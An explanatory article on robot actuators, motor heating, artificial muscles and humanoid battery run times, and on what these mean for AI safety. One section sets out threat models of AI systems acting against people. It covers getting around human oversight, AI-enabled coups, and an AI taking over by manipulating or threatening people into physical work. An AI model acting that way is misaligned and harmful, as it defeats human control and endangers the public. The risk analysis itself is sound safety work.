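# Cheap, energy-efficient robot actuators and the safety of physical AI systems

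## What is a robot actuator, and why might a better one matter for AI safety?

An actuator is the part of a robot that turns stored energy into force and movement. In most robots it is an electric motor with gears, and a typical robot arm has one at every joint. Actuators limit how much a robot can lift and how fast it can move. They also drain its battery and add to its price, so engineers keep trying to make them cheaper and more energy-efficient.

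Robot actuators are relevant to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. An AI system that runs in a data centre affects the physical world mostly through people, who can refuse to cooperate. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note on neglected topics in AI safety, argues that cheap, dexterous robots with plenty of power would remove that obstacle. It is much less clear how much of the change could come from better actuators, as opposed to better software, hands, repair, factories or rules.

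Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered machine that senses itself or its surroundings and physically affects them. This definition doesn't require AI. Surgeons steer some robots by remote control (teleoperation), and many factory arms repeat motions programmed in advance. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "embodied AI" for systems with learned intelligence that perceive, reason and act in a continuous loop with an environment. All of these machines can use the same actuator. An elbow motor responds to a given command the same way whether a surgeon, a fixed program or a neural network sent it.

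### How a robot lifts a bottle

Five quantities describe what happens at a robot's joint. Force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons. A small apple of 100 grams presses on your palm with about one newton. Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres, and equals the force times its distance from the axis. University of Central Florida's *Fixed-Axis Rotation* uses the example of a door, which swings easily if you push far from the hinges and slowly if you push close to them. Energy, measured in joules, is what it takes to do work. Lifting the apple one metre takes about one joule, an example from Science News Explores' *Scientists Say*. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws 2,000 watts or more, a phone charger perhaps ten or twenty. Efficiency is useful output divided by energy input. An old filament light bulb is inefficient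 because it turns nearly all its electricity into heat.

Suppose a robot arm holds a two-litre bottle of water in its gripper, half a metre from the elbow, and swings its forearm up from hanging straight down to level. The bottle weighs about 20 newtons, so the elbow must supply about 10 newton-metres of torque when the forearm is level (more in practice, because the forearm has weight too). Lifting the bottle half a metre takes about 10 joules. If the swing lasts one second, the average power is about 10 watts.

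The energy starts in the battery. Electronics directed by the controller send current to the motor, where it passes through coils of wire in a magnetic field and turns the rotor, the part that spins. More current gives proportionally more torque. But a motor of the right power tends to produce little torque and spin fast, at up to 10,000 revolutions per minute according to Northwestern University's *Actuation, Gearing, and Friction*. Most robot joints need high torque and low speed, so a precision gearbox called a reducer sits between the motor and the joint, lowering the speed and raising the torque. With a gear ratio of 100 and no losses, the motor has to supply only 0.1 newton-metres, about what the apple would exert from the end of a ten-centimetre lever, but it has to turn 25 times while the elbow turns through a quarter of a circle. A real reducer multiplies torque by somewhat less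 than its gear ratio because some is lost to friction.

Another drawback of gears is that they increase the rotor's inertia (its resistance to a change of speed) as felt at the joint. The rotor spins *G* times faster than the joint, where *G* is the gear ratio, and its kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed. Its inertia at the joint is therefore multiplied by *G*², which is 10,000 at a ratio of 100. Anyone who pushes the arm by hand has to move this inertia as well as the forearm's, and it adds to the impact if the arm bumps into someone. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) warns that using gears to reach an impressive static torque can increase friction, lower efficiency and make contact less safe.

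The last parts of the loop are the sensor and the controller. Many times a second, an encoder on the motor measures how far the rotor has turned, and the controller compares that angle with the target and raises or lowers the current to reduce the difference. Engineers call this closed-loop control. *Control Systems*, a university lecture by Peet, lists a furnace as an example of an actuator, and a furnace with a thermostat is also closed-loop. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because nothing in it measures the toast.

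Suppose the battery gave up 40 joules for this lift. The efficiency was then 25%, and the other 30 joules became heat. Next, the arm holds the bottle level and still. It now does no mechanical work at all, yet the elbow must go on supplying its 10 newton-metres, so unless a brake or a spring takes the load, current keeps flowing and the motor keeps warming up. A shelf would hold the same bottle for years and use nothing. The power that an actuator draws in this situation is its holding power. *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026) names high current during such static tasks as a cause of both overheating and shorter working time. (For robots that walk, engineers also quote the cost of transport, energy used divided by weight times distance.)

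It is therefore hard to say what makes one actuator better than another. Sunbeam argues that a peak torque figure means little unless one also knows the speed and posture at which the joint reached it and for how long. In human joints, walking requires a short burst of power at the ankle, while climbing stairs or lifting requires steady torque at low speed, which mainly tests how well an actuator copes with heat. For safety, the most relevant improvements are a lower price and less energy used per hour of useful work, and a design that improves one can worsen the other.

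Electric motors are the mainstream choice in humanoids, robots with a roughly human body plan, because they are efficient, quiet and easy to control precisely. Hydraulic actuators push a liquid into a cylinder, as an excavator does. They are very strong for their size, but they are also heavy, expensive and noisy, and they leak. *Explosive Output to Enhance Jumping Ability* (2025) notes that the robot maker Boston Dynamics has given up research on its hydraulic humanoid. Pneumatic actuators use compressed air, as many bus doors do, and usually need a hose to an outside supply. Artificial muscles are materials or pouches that contract or bend, with no rotating motor at the joint. One type, the electrohydraulic muscle, is made of liquid-filled pouches that electrodes squeeze under high voltage.

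Each family of actuators has trade-offs. For example, *Explosive Output to Enhance Jumping Ability* reports that electric humanoids still jump much less well than hydraulic robots or people. Comparisons across families are also less reliable than they look. *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics* (2026) ranks soft actuators only from low to high, because laboratories measured them under conditions too different to compare the numbers fairly.

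### From a cheaper joint to a safety problem

The case for worrying about actuators draws on several writers, and it runs in five steps:

1. Better actuators let robots work longer and cost less.
2. Learned controllers make that work useful.
3. Robots become numerous.
4. AI systems, or the people who direct them, then need fewer human hands.
5. Some harms become easier.

Better actuators would lengthen a robot's working day only if actuators use much of the battery's energy and nothing else stops the robot sooner. They would cut its price only if actuators make up a large part of it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists cost, energy inefficiency and battery life among the barriers to humanoids in the home. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, contrasts a human body that works for decades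 with a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair within days. Energy efficiency would close only part of that gap, because a robot with efficient actuators would still need frequent repairs if they wore out within a week.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that hardware is holding robots back. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Those machines lacked a cheap and competent operator. If that is right, better actuators would make useful robots cheaper but would not be what makes them useful.

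That job falls to the learned controller, the software that turns sensor readings into joint commands. Engineers train it by trial and error or from examples instead of programming it by hand. It would have to cope with objects and rooms that were absent from its training, for hours at a time, with nobody there to help. Efficient joints that let a robot stand all day are not much use if it cannot do tasks such as opening a jar. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, leans towards the robots' "brains" as the bigger bottleneck, while Lee puts more weight on hands, touch and durability.

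Robots become numerous only if buyers find them worth the money and factories can make enough motors, reducers, batteries and chips. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. A robot with only enough endurance for two productive hours a day would need about 70 weeks, not counting repairs. Binder also expects robots that don't look like people, such as factory arms and self-driving excavators, and Lee observes that a simpler machine can often do most of a job for less money.

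Having many robots does not necessarily reduce dependence on people. The robots would have to take over the jobs in which a human refusal matters. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) starts from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that loyal machines could end this dependence. A million robots that still relied on human technicians and miners would leave much of it in place. The most extreme case is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and grow in number with no human labour. Actuators are most directly relevant to this case. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that once AI systems can learn physical skills quickly, automating their own production will mainly require deploying them widely and "manufacturing enough actuators".

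Finally, better robots make a harm easier only if a shortage of people willing to carry it out was limiting it, and if locks, laws and guards do not compensate. Breaking into a computer needs no robot, while seizing and holding territory takes a great many people or machines. Some harms fall in between. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* suggests that a system able to attack chosen political leaders, or to run a biology laboratory by itself, could be catastrophic long before anyone has a robot army.

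### Accidents, misuse and AI systems that act against people

Robots can hurt people by accident, because somebody uses them to do harm, or because an AI system acts against human interests. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for robots that take open-ended instructions, calling the categories contextual hazards, adversarial actors and misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts harms by their cause. Mistakes come from the complexity of the world, misuse from a hostile user, and misalignment from the AI system itself. The paper also includes structural risks, which arise from many parties together, with no single party at fault.

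The two schemes differ on misalignment. For Sinha and colleagues, a robot that crushes a bag of crisps while picking it up is misaligned, because its owner wanted the crisps whole. Under the DeepMind definition, an AI system is misaligned only if it takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend, and crushing the crisps would count as a mistake. The narrower definition is the useful one for worries about AI systems acting against people, because clumsiness and opposition need very different remedies.

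A robot needs hardly any capability to cause an accident. A preprogrammed arm with no AI can break a bone if someone stands in the wrong place, and Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe accidental harm as a longstanding issue in industrial robotics. Robots that do housework add hazards that no force limit would prevent. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Cheaper actuators could increase the number of such injuries by putting more robots near people, even if no robot could ever replace a soldier or a repair technician.

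Misuse requires a machine that follows orders and a person who gives it harmful ones. The person can supply most of the intelligence, as the pilot of a remotely controlled armed drone does. Perlo and colleagues note that AI-controlled drones built to kill are already in use, although fully autonomous military robots are not yet common in combat. Misuse also overlaps with accidents. Feng and colleagues point out that a laser aimed at a robot's distance sensor can cause the same collision as a chance reflection, even though engineers traditionally treat deliberate attacks as a security problem and random faults as a safety problem.

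To act against people on a large scale, an AI system would also have to plan over long periods, get around human oversight and control enough machines to matter. To outlast its human helpers, it would have to repair power plants, mine quartz and make its own chips. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra writes that today's AI systems clearly lack the abilities to do this. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in charge without being fully self-sufficient, by manipulating or threatening people into doing key physical tasks for them.

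## Where does a robot's energy go, and how long can it work?

A robot's battery drains even when the robot isn't moving. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X2-N*, had a 31-kilogram humanoid stand still for five minutes and found that it drew 74 watts, while its joints produced less than half a watt of mechanical power. The rest ran the computer, communication modules and motor electronics, or became heat in the motors keeping the robot upright. Better actuators can reduce only some of this consumption, so how much longer a robot could work with them depends on where its energy goes.

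### Why a motor heats up while it holds still

A motor's coils produce heat at a rate equal to their resistance times the square of the current, and the current is proportional to the torque. Engineers combine the two facts in one number, the motor constant, which is the motor's torque divided by the square root of the heat it gives off. Its unit is the newton-metre per root watt. For a motor that is holding still:

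heat = (motor torque ÷ motor constant)²

A joint holding 20 newton-metres through a 10:1 reducer needs 2 newton-metres from its motor, ignoring friction. If the motor constant is 0.2, the motor gives off (2 ÷ 0.2)² = 100 watts of heat, as much as an old filament light bulb, while doing no mechanical work. Doubling the load would raise the heat to 400 watts, because heat increases with the square of the torque.

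A higher gear ratio greatly reduces the heat. With a 20:1 reducer, the motor supplies 1 newton-metre and the heat falls to 25 watts, and at 100:1 it falls to 1 watt. The rotor's inertia at the joint grows by the same factor as the heat falls, so going from 10:1 to 100:1 removes 99% of the heat but makes the rotor 100 times harder to push around.

A higher gear ratio also makes the joint slower. In X2-N, the humanoid that Ning and colleagues built, one actuator has a gear ratio of 36 and reaches 20 newton-metres and 130 revolutions per minute. A similar one with a ratio of 72 reaches 40 newton-metres but only 65 revolutions per minute. High-ratio gearboxes are heavier too, and they lose more energy to friction. According to *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles*, robot designers increasingly combine strong motors with low gear ratios.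 Their robots move faster and survive impacts better, but draw more current whenever they hold something.

Designers can also reduce the torque that the motor has to hold. A brake takes the whole load, but only while the joint stays put. A spring mounted alongside the motor can carry part of the load and still let the joint move. If it carried half of the 20 newton-metres, the heat would drop from 100 watts to 25. The ankle design in *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator* does this for two directions of movement with a single gas spring, although the evidence for it comes from simulations. Springs add weight and bulk, and one that helps in one posture can get in the way in another. (Some artificial muscles can hold a load for almost nothing.)

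Posture also affects power use. When X2-N rolled on its wheels at about 0.6 metres per second, it drew 117 watts with its knees bent and 99 watts with them straight. Bent knees need constant torque, while straight legs carry much of the weight through their structure, as a person's do.

Heat can stop a joint long before the battery is empty. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a motor that has warmed by 60 degrees gives off nearly a quarter more heat for the same torque, which warms it further. Ning and colleagues list overheated joints among the causes of failure when X2-N repeatedly switched between feet and wheels, and found that poor cooling reduced the torque its ankles could produce.

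### Where the energy goes in a humanoid's arm

The most detailed recent measurements come from the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, studied its left arm, which has seven joints. They hung the robot in a safety harness, had it stand, and moved the arm along 1,017 paths at five speeds while sensors on board recorded the power. They discarded 120 runs, most of them because the legs had been working to keep the robot balanced and had contaminated the reading. They then fitted a model that splits the power into five parts:

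- mechanical work
- copper loss, the heat in the motor's coils, which grows with the square of the torque
- Coulomb friction, a steady drag that costs power in proportion to speed
- viscous friction, which costs power in proportion to the square of the speed
- a small extra cost when several joints move at once

The model explained 93% of the variation in the 897 runs that remained. The researchers also tested it on 46 new runs at speeds it had not been fitted to. In those runs, copper loss made up 42% of the predicted power, viscous friction 38% and mechanical work only 10%. Coulomb friction and the extra power used by combined movements each made up a little under 5%. These shares depend on the motions chosen. At least one of the test runs drew 122 watts, whereas no run in the main dataset drew more than 27.

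The losses also differ from joint to joint. Deniz and colleagues identify viscous friction as the dominant loss in the joint that swings the arm forward and in all three wrist joints. Copper loss dominates in the elbow and in the joint that twists the upper arm, and Coulomb friction dominates in the joint that lifts the arm sideways. This ranking is less reliable than the overall shares because it compares coefficients that have different units. The same joint will lose more to viscous friction when it moves fast and more to copper loss in its coils when it holds a heavy box. For the twisting joint, the two coefficients are almost equal (0.280 and 0.275). The wrist figures may also include the effort of swinging the robot's hand.

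Holding the two-litre bottle of water level requires 10 newton-metres at the elbow. The elbow's copper loss is about 0.39 watts per newton-metre squared, so holding the bottle would produce some 39 watts of heat. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from tests in which the arm carried only its own hand.

Waving the G1's arm added at most 27 watts in the main dataset, while the whole robot drew 135 watts at rest. Even a perfectly efficient arm actuator would therefore barely extend the time the G1 can spend on light work with its arms, though this conclusion doesn't apply to heavy lifting or walking.

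### How much longer would a more efficient robot run?

A walking robot's run time depends on its cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance), which has no unit. Dragging a box along a floor with a force equal to its own weight would have a cost of transport of 1. The net cost of transport counts the actuators only, and the total cost counts everything on board, including the computers. Power follows directly from it:

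power = cost of transport × mass × gravity × speed

A hypothetical 35-kilogram robot with a net cost of transport of 1.0 needs about 343 watts to walk at one metre per second (1.0 × 35 × 9.81 × 1). If its computers and sensors need another 150 watts, the robot draws 493 watts, and a one-kilowatt-hour battery lasts about 2.0 hours. Its total cost of transport is 1.44.

If better actuators halved the power needed for movement, the battery would last 3.1 hours rather than 4, because the computers would still need 150 watts. Even if movement used no power, the robot would stop after less than seven hours.

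| Change to the illustrative robot | Power | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 493 W | 2.0 hours |
| Computers and sensors use half as much | 418 W | 2.4 hours |
| Movement costs half as much | 322 W | 3.1 hours |
| A second battery that weighs 5 kg | 542 W | 3.7 hours |
| Movement costs a tenth as much | 184 W | 5.4 hours |
| Movement costs nothing | 150 W | 6.7 hours |

The second battery doesn't double the run time because the robot has to carry it. (The five-kilogram figure is based on an assumed 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable value for a lithium-ion pack.) If movement took half as much energy, the robot could still work for two hours on a battery about a third smaller, and the lower weight would save a little more energy.

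The electricity is cheap. Twenty hours of this work take about 10 kilowatt-hours, which cost $2 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10 cents per hour of work. The worker in Binder's calculation costs $30 an hour. Halving the cost of movement would save about 70 cents over the whole 20 hours, which is too little to be a reason to buy a robot. Efficient actuators are valuable because they can extend run time, reduce heat and allow a lighter battery.

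Figures for X2-N help show how realistic the example is. Its total cost of transport was between 1.0 and 1.7 on feet, and between 0.3 and 0.7 on wheels with straight knees. Part of the difference comes from speed, because a slower robot's computers run for longer, and so use more energy, over each metre. The energy and power figures together imply that X2-N walked at only about a third of a metre per second when commanded to walk at one metre per second, whereas on wheels it reached the commanded speed. Subtracting the 74 watts that it drew while standing gives a rough net cost of transport of 0.4 for its most economical walk and 0.1 for its most economical roll.

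In that walk, the standing power made up 58% of the total. Halving the other 42% would have extended the run time by only about a quarter. The illustrative robot, in which movement takes 70% of the energy, is therefore a fairly favourable case for better actuators. Software can also reduce the energy needed for movement by finding better gaits.

People use less energy than this to walk. A 70-kilogram person walking at 1.3 metres per second burns roughly 300 watts of food energy, about 80 of which they would burn even at rest. Their total cost of transport is therefore about 0.3, and their net cost is about 0.25. In X2-N's best walk, the total cost was three times a person's but the net cost was less than twice a person's, so its legs were not the main reason for the gap.

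Humans can work longer than robots mostly because they store more energy. A kilogram of body fat holds about nine kilowatt-hours, about 45 times as much as a kilogram of battery at the density assumed above. A person would burn about 2.4 kilowatt-hours in eight hours of walking, close to the capacity of the largest batteries in today's humanoids. People can draw on their reserves for days, and they can take in more energy by eating during a lunch break.

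### Battery sizes and claimed run times

Most humanoids with legs carry less than one kilowatt-hour, according to Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries*, because the torso has little room and the legs have to carry the weight. There are exceptions. Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* gives 2.3 kilowatt-hours for the American company's Figure 03 and promises five hours "at peak performance". heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* puts it at about four hours in practice. Dividing capacity by run time gives the average power that each claim implies:

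| Robot | Battery | Run time | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 (Figure AI, heise) | 2.3 kWh | 4 to 5 hours | 460 to 575 W |
| Tesla Optimus V2 (Zhu and Wang) | 2.3 kWh | about 2 hours, moving | about 1,150 W |
| Unitree H1 (Zhu and Wang) | 0.86 kWh | under 4 hours, static | over 216 W |
| Humanoids on wheels (Zhu and Wang) | over 1.5 kWh | over 6 hours | roughly 250 W |

The figures suggest that the illustrative robot's 493 watts is in the right range. They can't be used to rank the robots by efficiency, because one was moving and another was standing. For the same reason, a run time means little unless the maker states what the robot was doing.

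Claimed running times rose quickly during 2026. In July, customers complained about the two to four hours that the Chinese maker UBTECH promised for its U1 companion robot. The company replied that this was typical of full-size humanoids (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). In August, *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) reported up to eight hours for another maker's robot. By the end of November, UBTECH had its own eight-hour robot, the 59-kilogram Walker S3, for sorting, handling and inspection (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). "Up to" eight hours could mean eight hours of light duties. At the 460 watts implied by Figure AI's claim, eight hours would take 3.7 kilowatt-hours.

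Bigger batteries add a hazard, because a damaged lithium-ion cell can overheat and cause neighbouring cells to overheat too. Figure AI designed its battery pack to contain any flames if one cell fails and to survive a one-metre drop onto concrete. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* points out that packs with more energy need stronger protection, while safer battery chemistries store less energy. An efficient robot can avoid some of this trade-off by carrying a smaller battery.

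### Working beyond a single charge

A robot can work longer than its battery lasts if it swaps batteries, takes charging breaks or plugs into the mains. Swapping takes minutes. The Walker S3 has two batteries and stays on while one is replaced, and Galbot's S1 changes its own batteries. Zhu and Wang report that Fourier Intelligence, Leju Robotics and Apptronik are also deploying dual-battery systems. A site that swaps batteries needs spare packs, a charging rack and a person or machine to do the swapping.

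Charging breaks need less equipment but keep the robot idle. Figure 03 charges at up to two kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. Its battery also forms part of the torso's structure, which saves weight but rules out quick battery swaps like UBTECH's. For round-the-clock work, Figure has its robots take turns.

In May 2026 Figure AI streamed such a rotation live. It had planned an eight-hour shift of sorting packages and let it run for 200 hours. When one robot's charge ran low, another took its place at the conveyor belt and the first went to a wireless charging station. heise reports that three robots handled 249,560 packages in that time, or one every 2.9 seconds. In an earlier ten-hour contest against an intern, a single robot had averaged 2.83 seconds, so the changeovers cost hardly any output. (The intern won narrowly.)

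Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no failures apart from small errors such as dropped packages. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, counts four robots instead of three and notes that all the evidence comes from the company's own stream. The run is good evidence that a group of robots can keep one simple workstation going for days, but not that a single robot can. The buyer also has to pay for the robots that are charging.

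Other long shifts are harder to interpret. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's previous model worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday at a car factory in Spartanburg. Over the 11-month deployment, it worked more than 1,250 hours, or about 125 such shifts. In November 2026, six robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot staffed a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and completed 1,730 tasks, an average of 12 per robot per hour. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) cautions that it is unclear from the reports whether the robots took charging breaks or had human help.

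How much working time an efficient actuator adds depends on which of these methods a site uses. If the illustrative robot needs an hour to charge, it can work about 16 hours a day, and halving the energy it uses to move raises this to 18. If it swaps batteries in three minutes instead, it already works more than 23 hours a day, and the same improvement adds about 12 minutes, while on mains power it adds no time.

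Sources disagree about how urgent the battery problem is. McKinsey calls the battery the main obstacle to covering shifts of eight to 12 hours, and regards more efficient transmissions and lighter structures as secondary. Zhu and Wang observe that most robot makers barely mention batteries, and think the makers are right to focus elsewhere, because a longer run time does not make an unreliable robot useful. For factories and warehouses, the 200-hour run supports Zhu and Wang, since swapping and rotation are already available and do not require better actuators.

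A robot that stays in one place, such as an arm at a conveyor belt, a machine tool or a laboratory bench, can run on mains power. Robots that move around a warehouse or a hospital need batteries because a cable would get in the way, but they are never far from a charger. A household robot might do a few hours of chores a day and charge overnight. Today's batteries are good enough, or nearly so, for these mobile robots.

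Run time seriously limits work far from a power supply, such as forestry, searching collapsed buildings or long patrols. The illustrative robot can walk about 7 kilometres on one charge, so it must turn back after 3.6. Halving the energy it uses for movement would extend the total distance to 11 kilometres. The same limit applies to robots used against people. Until they can carry or seize their own energy supply, anyone who cuts the power to their chargers can stop most of them within a working day.

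## Are artificial muscles more efficient than electric motors?

Some artificial muscles can hold a load still using far less energy than an electric motor, but there is little evidence that they move things more efficiently. An actuator does no mechanical work while holding a load still, so its efficiency is zero however little power it draws. The most striking figure in favour of artificial muscles, about 1% of a motor's energy use, comes from a 2024 experiment in which the motors used most of their energy for holding.

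### How the main types contract

An electrohydraulic muscle is a flat pouch of thin plastic film, filled with an insulating liquid and partly covered by an electrode on each side. A high voltage makes the electrodes attract each other, and they close gradually, starting at the edge where they are nearest. Joo, Fukushima and colleagues (2026) describe this movement as "zipping" in *Ultralight soft electrostatic actuators based on solid-liquid-gas architectures*. It pushes the liquid into the uncovered part of the pouch. The film bends but doesn't stretch, so the pouch shortens as it becomes rounder, and a chain of pouches can pull on a tendon. Many of these muscles are called HASELs (hydraulically amplified self-healing electrostatic actuators). They are "self-healing" because the liquid flows back after a spark and insulates the electrodes again.

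Tynan, Gunawardana and colleagues (2025), in *Review of Electrohydraulic Actuators Inspired by the HASEL Actuator*, compare 21 designs and give the usual voltage as 2,000 to 10,000 volts. The formula for the force between two closed electrodes explains why it is so high:

force = (ε × area × voltage²) ÷ (2 × gap²)

Here ε is the permittivity of the film, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field. With 8,000 volts across two layers of polypropylene film, each 18 micrometres thick, the electrodes squeeze the film with a pressure of about 480 kilopascals, nearly five times atmospheric pressure. At 800 volts, the pressure is a hundredth of that. To halve the voltage without losing force, a designer has to halve the gap between the electrodes or find a film with four times the permittivity.

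Two electrodes with an insulator between them form a capacitor. Once charged, they keep attracting each other while drawing only a small leakage current. Their force depends on voltage, whereas a motor's torque depends on current, which is why an electrohydraulic muscle uses so little power to hold a load.

A dielectric elastomer muscle is also a capacitor, but it uses a sheet of soft rubber instead of the liquid. The voltage squeezes the sheet thinner, and it spreads sideways. One thin sheet moves very little, so engineers stack many to get a useful pull. Harvard SEAS's *Artificial muscles for soft robots* describes a muscle of this kind that lifts one kilogram. Joo and colleagues note that the stacks need specialised manufacturing and are often unreliable.

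Pneumatic muscles run on compressed air. *Biomimetic Artificial Muscles Inspired by Nature’s Volume-Change Actuation Mechanisms* describes a common design, in which a rubber bladder sits inside a braided mesh. When air widens the bladder, the mesh shortens. A closed valve traps the air, so this muscle too can hold a load with very little energy if it doesn't leak. Feng, Feng and Li (2026), in *Multi-Mode Pneumatic Artificial Muscles Driven by Hybrid Positive-Negative Pressure*, made a flat version by heat-sealing fabric. Compressed air inflates a row of pouches, and a vacuum then pulls the gaps between them closed.

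Most pneumatic muscles depend on a separate compressor. Researchers at MIT and the Politecnico di Bari in Italy put a pump inside the muscle and filled it with liquid instead of air. MIT News' *A new type of electrically driven artificial muscle fiber* explains that an electric field injects charge into the liquid, creating ions that drag the rest of the liquid along. The pump has no moving parts and is not much thicker than a toothpick. It sits between two thin braided muscles and pushes liquid from one into the other, so that one contracts as the other relaxes. The pair needs no outside tank, but it must be filled under pressure because vapour bubbles can otherwise form at the pump's inlet and cause an electrical breakdown. The pump presumably has to keep running to hold a load, since nothing else stops the liquid from flowing back.

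Heat drives the other two types. A shape-memory alloy, usually nickel and titanium, has one crystal structure when cool and another when hot. A cool wire stretches easily. When an electric current heats it, the crystals rearrange and the wire pulls back to its original length with great force. The wire must stay hot to keep pulling, so, like a motor, it uses energy even when holding still. *Development and Testing of Novel Soft Sleeve Actuators* (Abboodi, 2025) describes these alloys as strong but slow, with little recoverable movement.

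A twisted polymer muscle can be simply nylon fishing line twisted until it coils. Heat tends to untwist the fibre, and the coil converts the untwisting into a pull. *Mechanics of hierarchical twisted and coiled polymer artificial muscles* (Xiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical efficiency of 0.5 to 2% for nylon. The muscle is a heat engine, and even a perfect heat engine working between 50°C and 150°C can turn only about 24% of its heat into work. Nylon muscles fall far below that because most of the heat escapes and the fibres rub against each other.

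The table compares these types with a motor and with human muscle. The figures for motors, for shape-memory alloys and for the efficiency of human muscle are typical values. A dash means no comparable figure is available. Most of the power figures are brief peaks, and those for artificial muscles exclude any separate compressor or voltage supply.

| Actuator | Efficiency when moving | Power per kg | Contraction | Voltage or temperature | Cycle life | Power supply on board? |
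|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor with gears | 70–90% at its best speed | hundreds of watts | none (it rotates) | 24–60 V | many millions of turns | yes |
| Human muscle | 20–25% | 50–200 W | about 20% | 37°C | decades, with self-repair | yes |
| Electrohydraulic (Tynan and colleagues; Joo and colleagues) | — | 160 W with liquid, 1,600 W with mostly air | up to 15% | 2–10 kV | 100,000, weaker after 1,000 | no |
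| Dielectric elastomer | — | — | — | kilovolts | often unreliable | usually no |
| Pneumatic pouches (Feng, Feng and Li) | 57% peak, 5.5% over full stroke | 499 W | 43% | compressed air and vacuum | 11% less contraction after 5,000 | no |
| Liquid-filled fibre with built-in pump (MIT News) | — | 50 W | 20% | high voltage | — | yes |
| Shape-memory alloy | a few per cent | — | about 4% | 70–100°C | thousands to millions | usually no |
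| Twisted polymer (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.5–2% in nylon | up to 5,300 W | up to 49% | 50–150°C | over 1 million at best | no |

The best figures in a row do not always come from the same device. For example, the 5,300 watts per kilogram for twisted polymers comes from nylon, and the million cycles from polyethylene.

### The robotic leg that used 1.2% of a motor's energy

The figure of about 1% comes from a robotic leg built by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *Electrohydraulic musculoskeletal robotic leg for agile, adaptive, yet energy-efficient locomotion* (Buchner, Fukushima and colleagues, 2024) describes the leg, which had a skeleton of carbon-fibre tubes with a hip and a knee. Opposing pairs of electrohydraulic muscles moved each joint, as the biceps and triceps move the elbow, by pulling on tendons made from fishing line. The whole leg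 weighed 225 grams.

A boom held the leg upright and let it hop in a circle, while a counterweight balanced the boom and the cables. The leg drew power from up to four separate high-voltage amplifiers, which could supply from −10,000 to +10,000 volts. The leg's weight did not include any of this equipment.

The leg jumped 128 millimetres, about 40% of its own height, and hopped three times a second. It crossed grass, sand, gravel and large rocks using a single repeating pattern of voltages. It needed no sensors to correct its steps because the soft muscles adjusted to the ground by themselves.

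Its lowest net cost of transport was 0.73 at its normal weight and 0.83 when weighted to a total of 391 grams to simulate carrying a battery and electronics. These figures exclude losses in the converter that a mobile robot would need to produce the high voltage. At the typical converter efficiency of 75% that Buchner and colleagues cite, 0.73 becomes about 0.97.

That is a low cost of transport for a machine of this size, but not in absolute terms. A person's net cost of transport is about 0.25, and the rough estimate for X2-N, which uses electric motors, was 0.4 at its most economical walk. Small animals and robots generally use more energy per unit of weight and distance than large ones, so the comparison doesn't prove that motors are better. But it gives no reason to expect a humanoid to use less energy walking with these muscles.

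To compare the muscles with motors, the team built a second leg of the same size and weight with two electric motors and made both legs squat repeatedly. The motor-driven leg drew 25.3 watts on average and the muscle-driven leg 0.306 watts, or 1.2% as much. When the legs only held themselves up, the motor-driven leg drew 17 watts and the muscle-driven leg 0.0094 watts, or about 0.06% as much.

Very little of the motors' power went into lifting. Raising 225 grams by ten centimetres takes about 0.2 joules, so a leg that squats once a second needs a fraction of a watt for mechanical work. Nearly all the rest heated the motors' coils as they resisted gravity, so the squatting test mainly measured the power needed to hold the leg up.

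The motors also had no gears. Buchner and colleagues chose this "direct-drive" design because it was simple, matched the muscles' weight and was easy to push back by hand, but they acknowledge that a geared leg would probably be more efficient. A motor's holding heat falls with the square of its gear ratio, so by this estimate a 10:1 reducer would cut the holding power from 17 watts to 0.17, and the average while squatting from 25.3 watts to about 0.25, slightly less than the muscles used. A real reducer would save less because it adds friction, weight and inertia. Even so, a fairly modest gearbox could remove most of the muscles' advantage in the squatting test, though the muscles would still need only about an eighteenth of the geared motor's power to hold a load.

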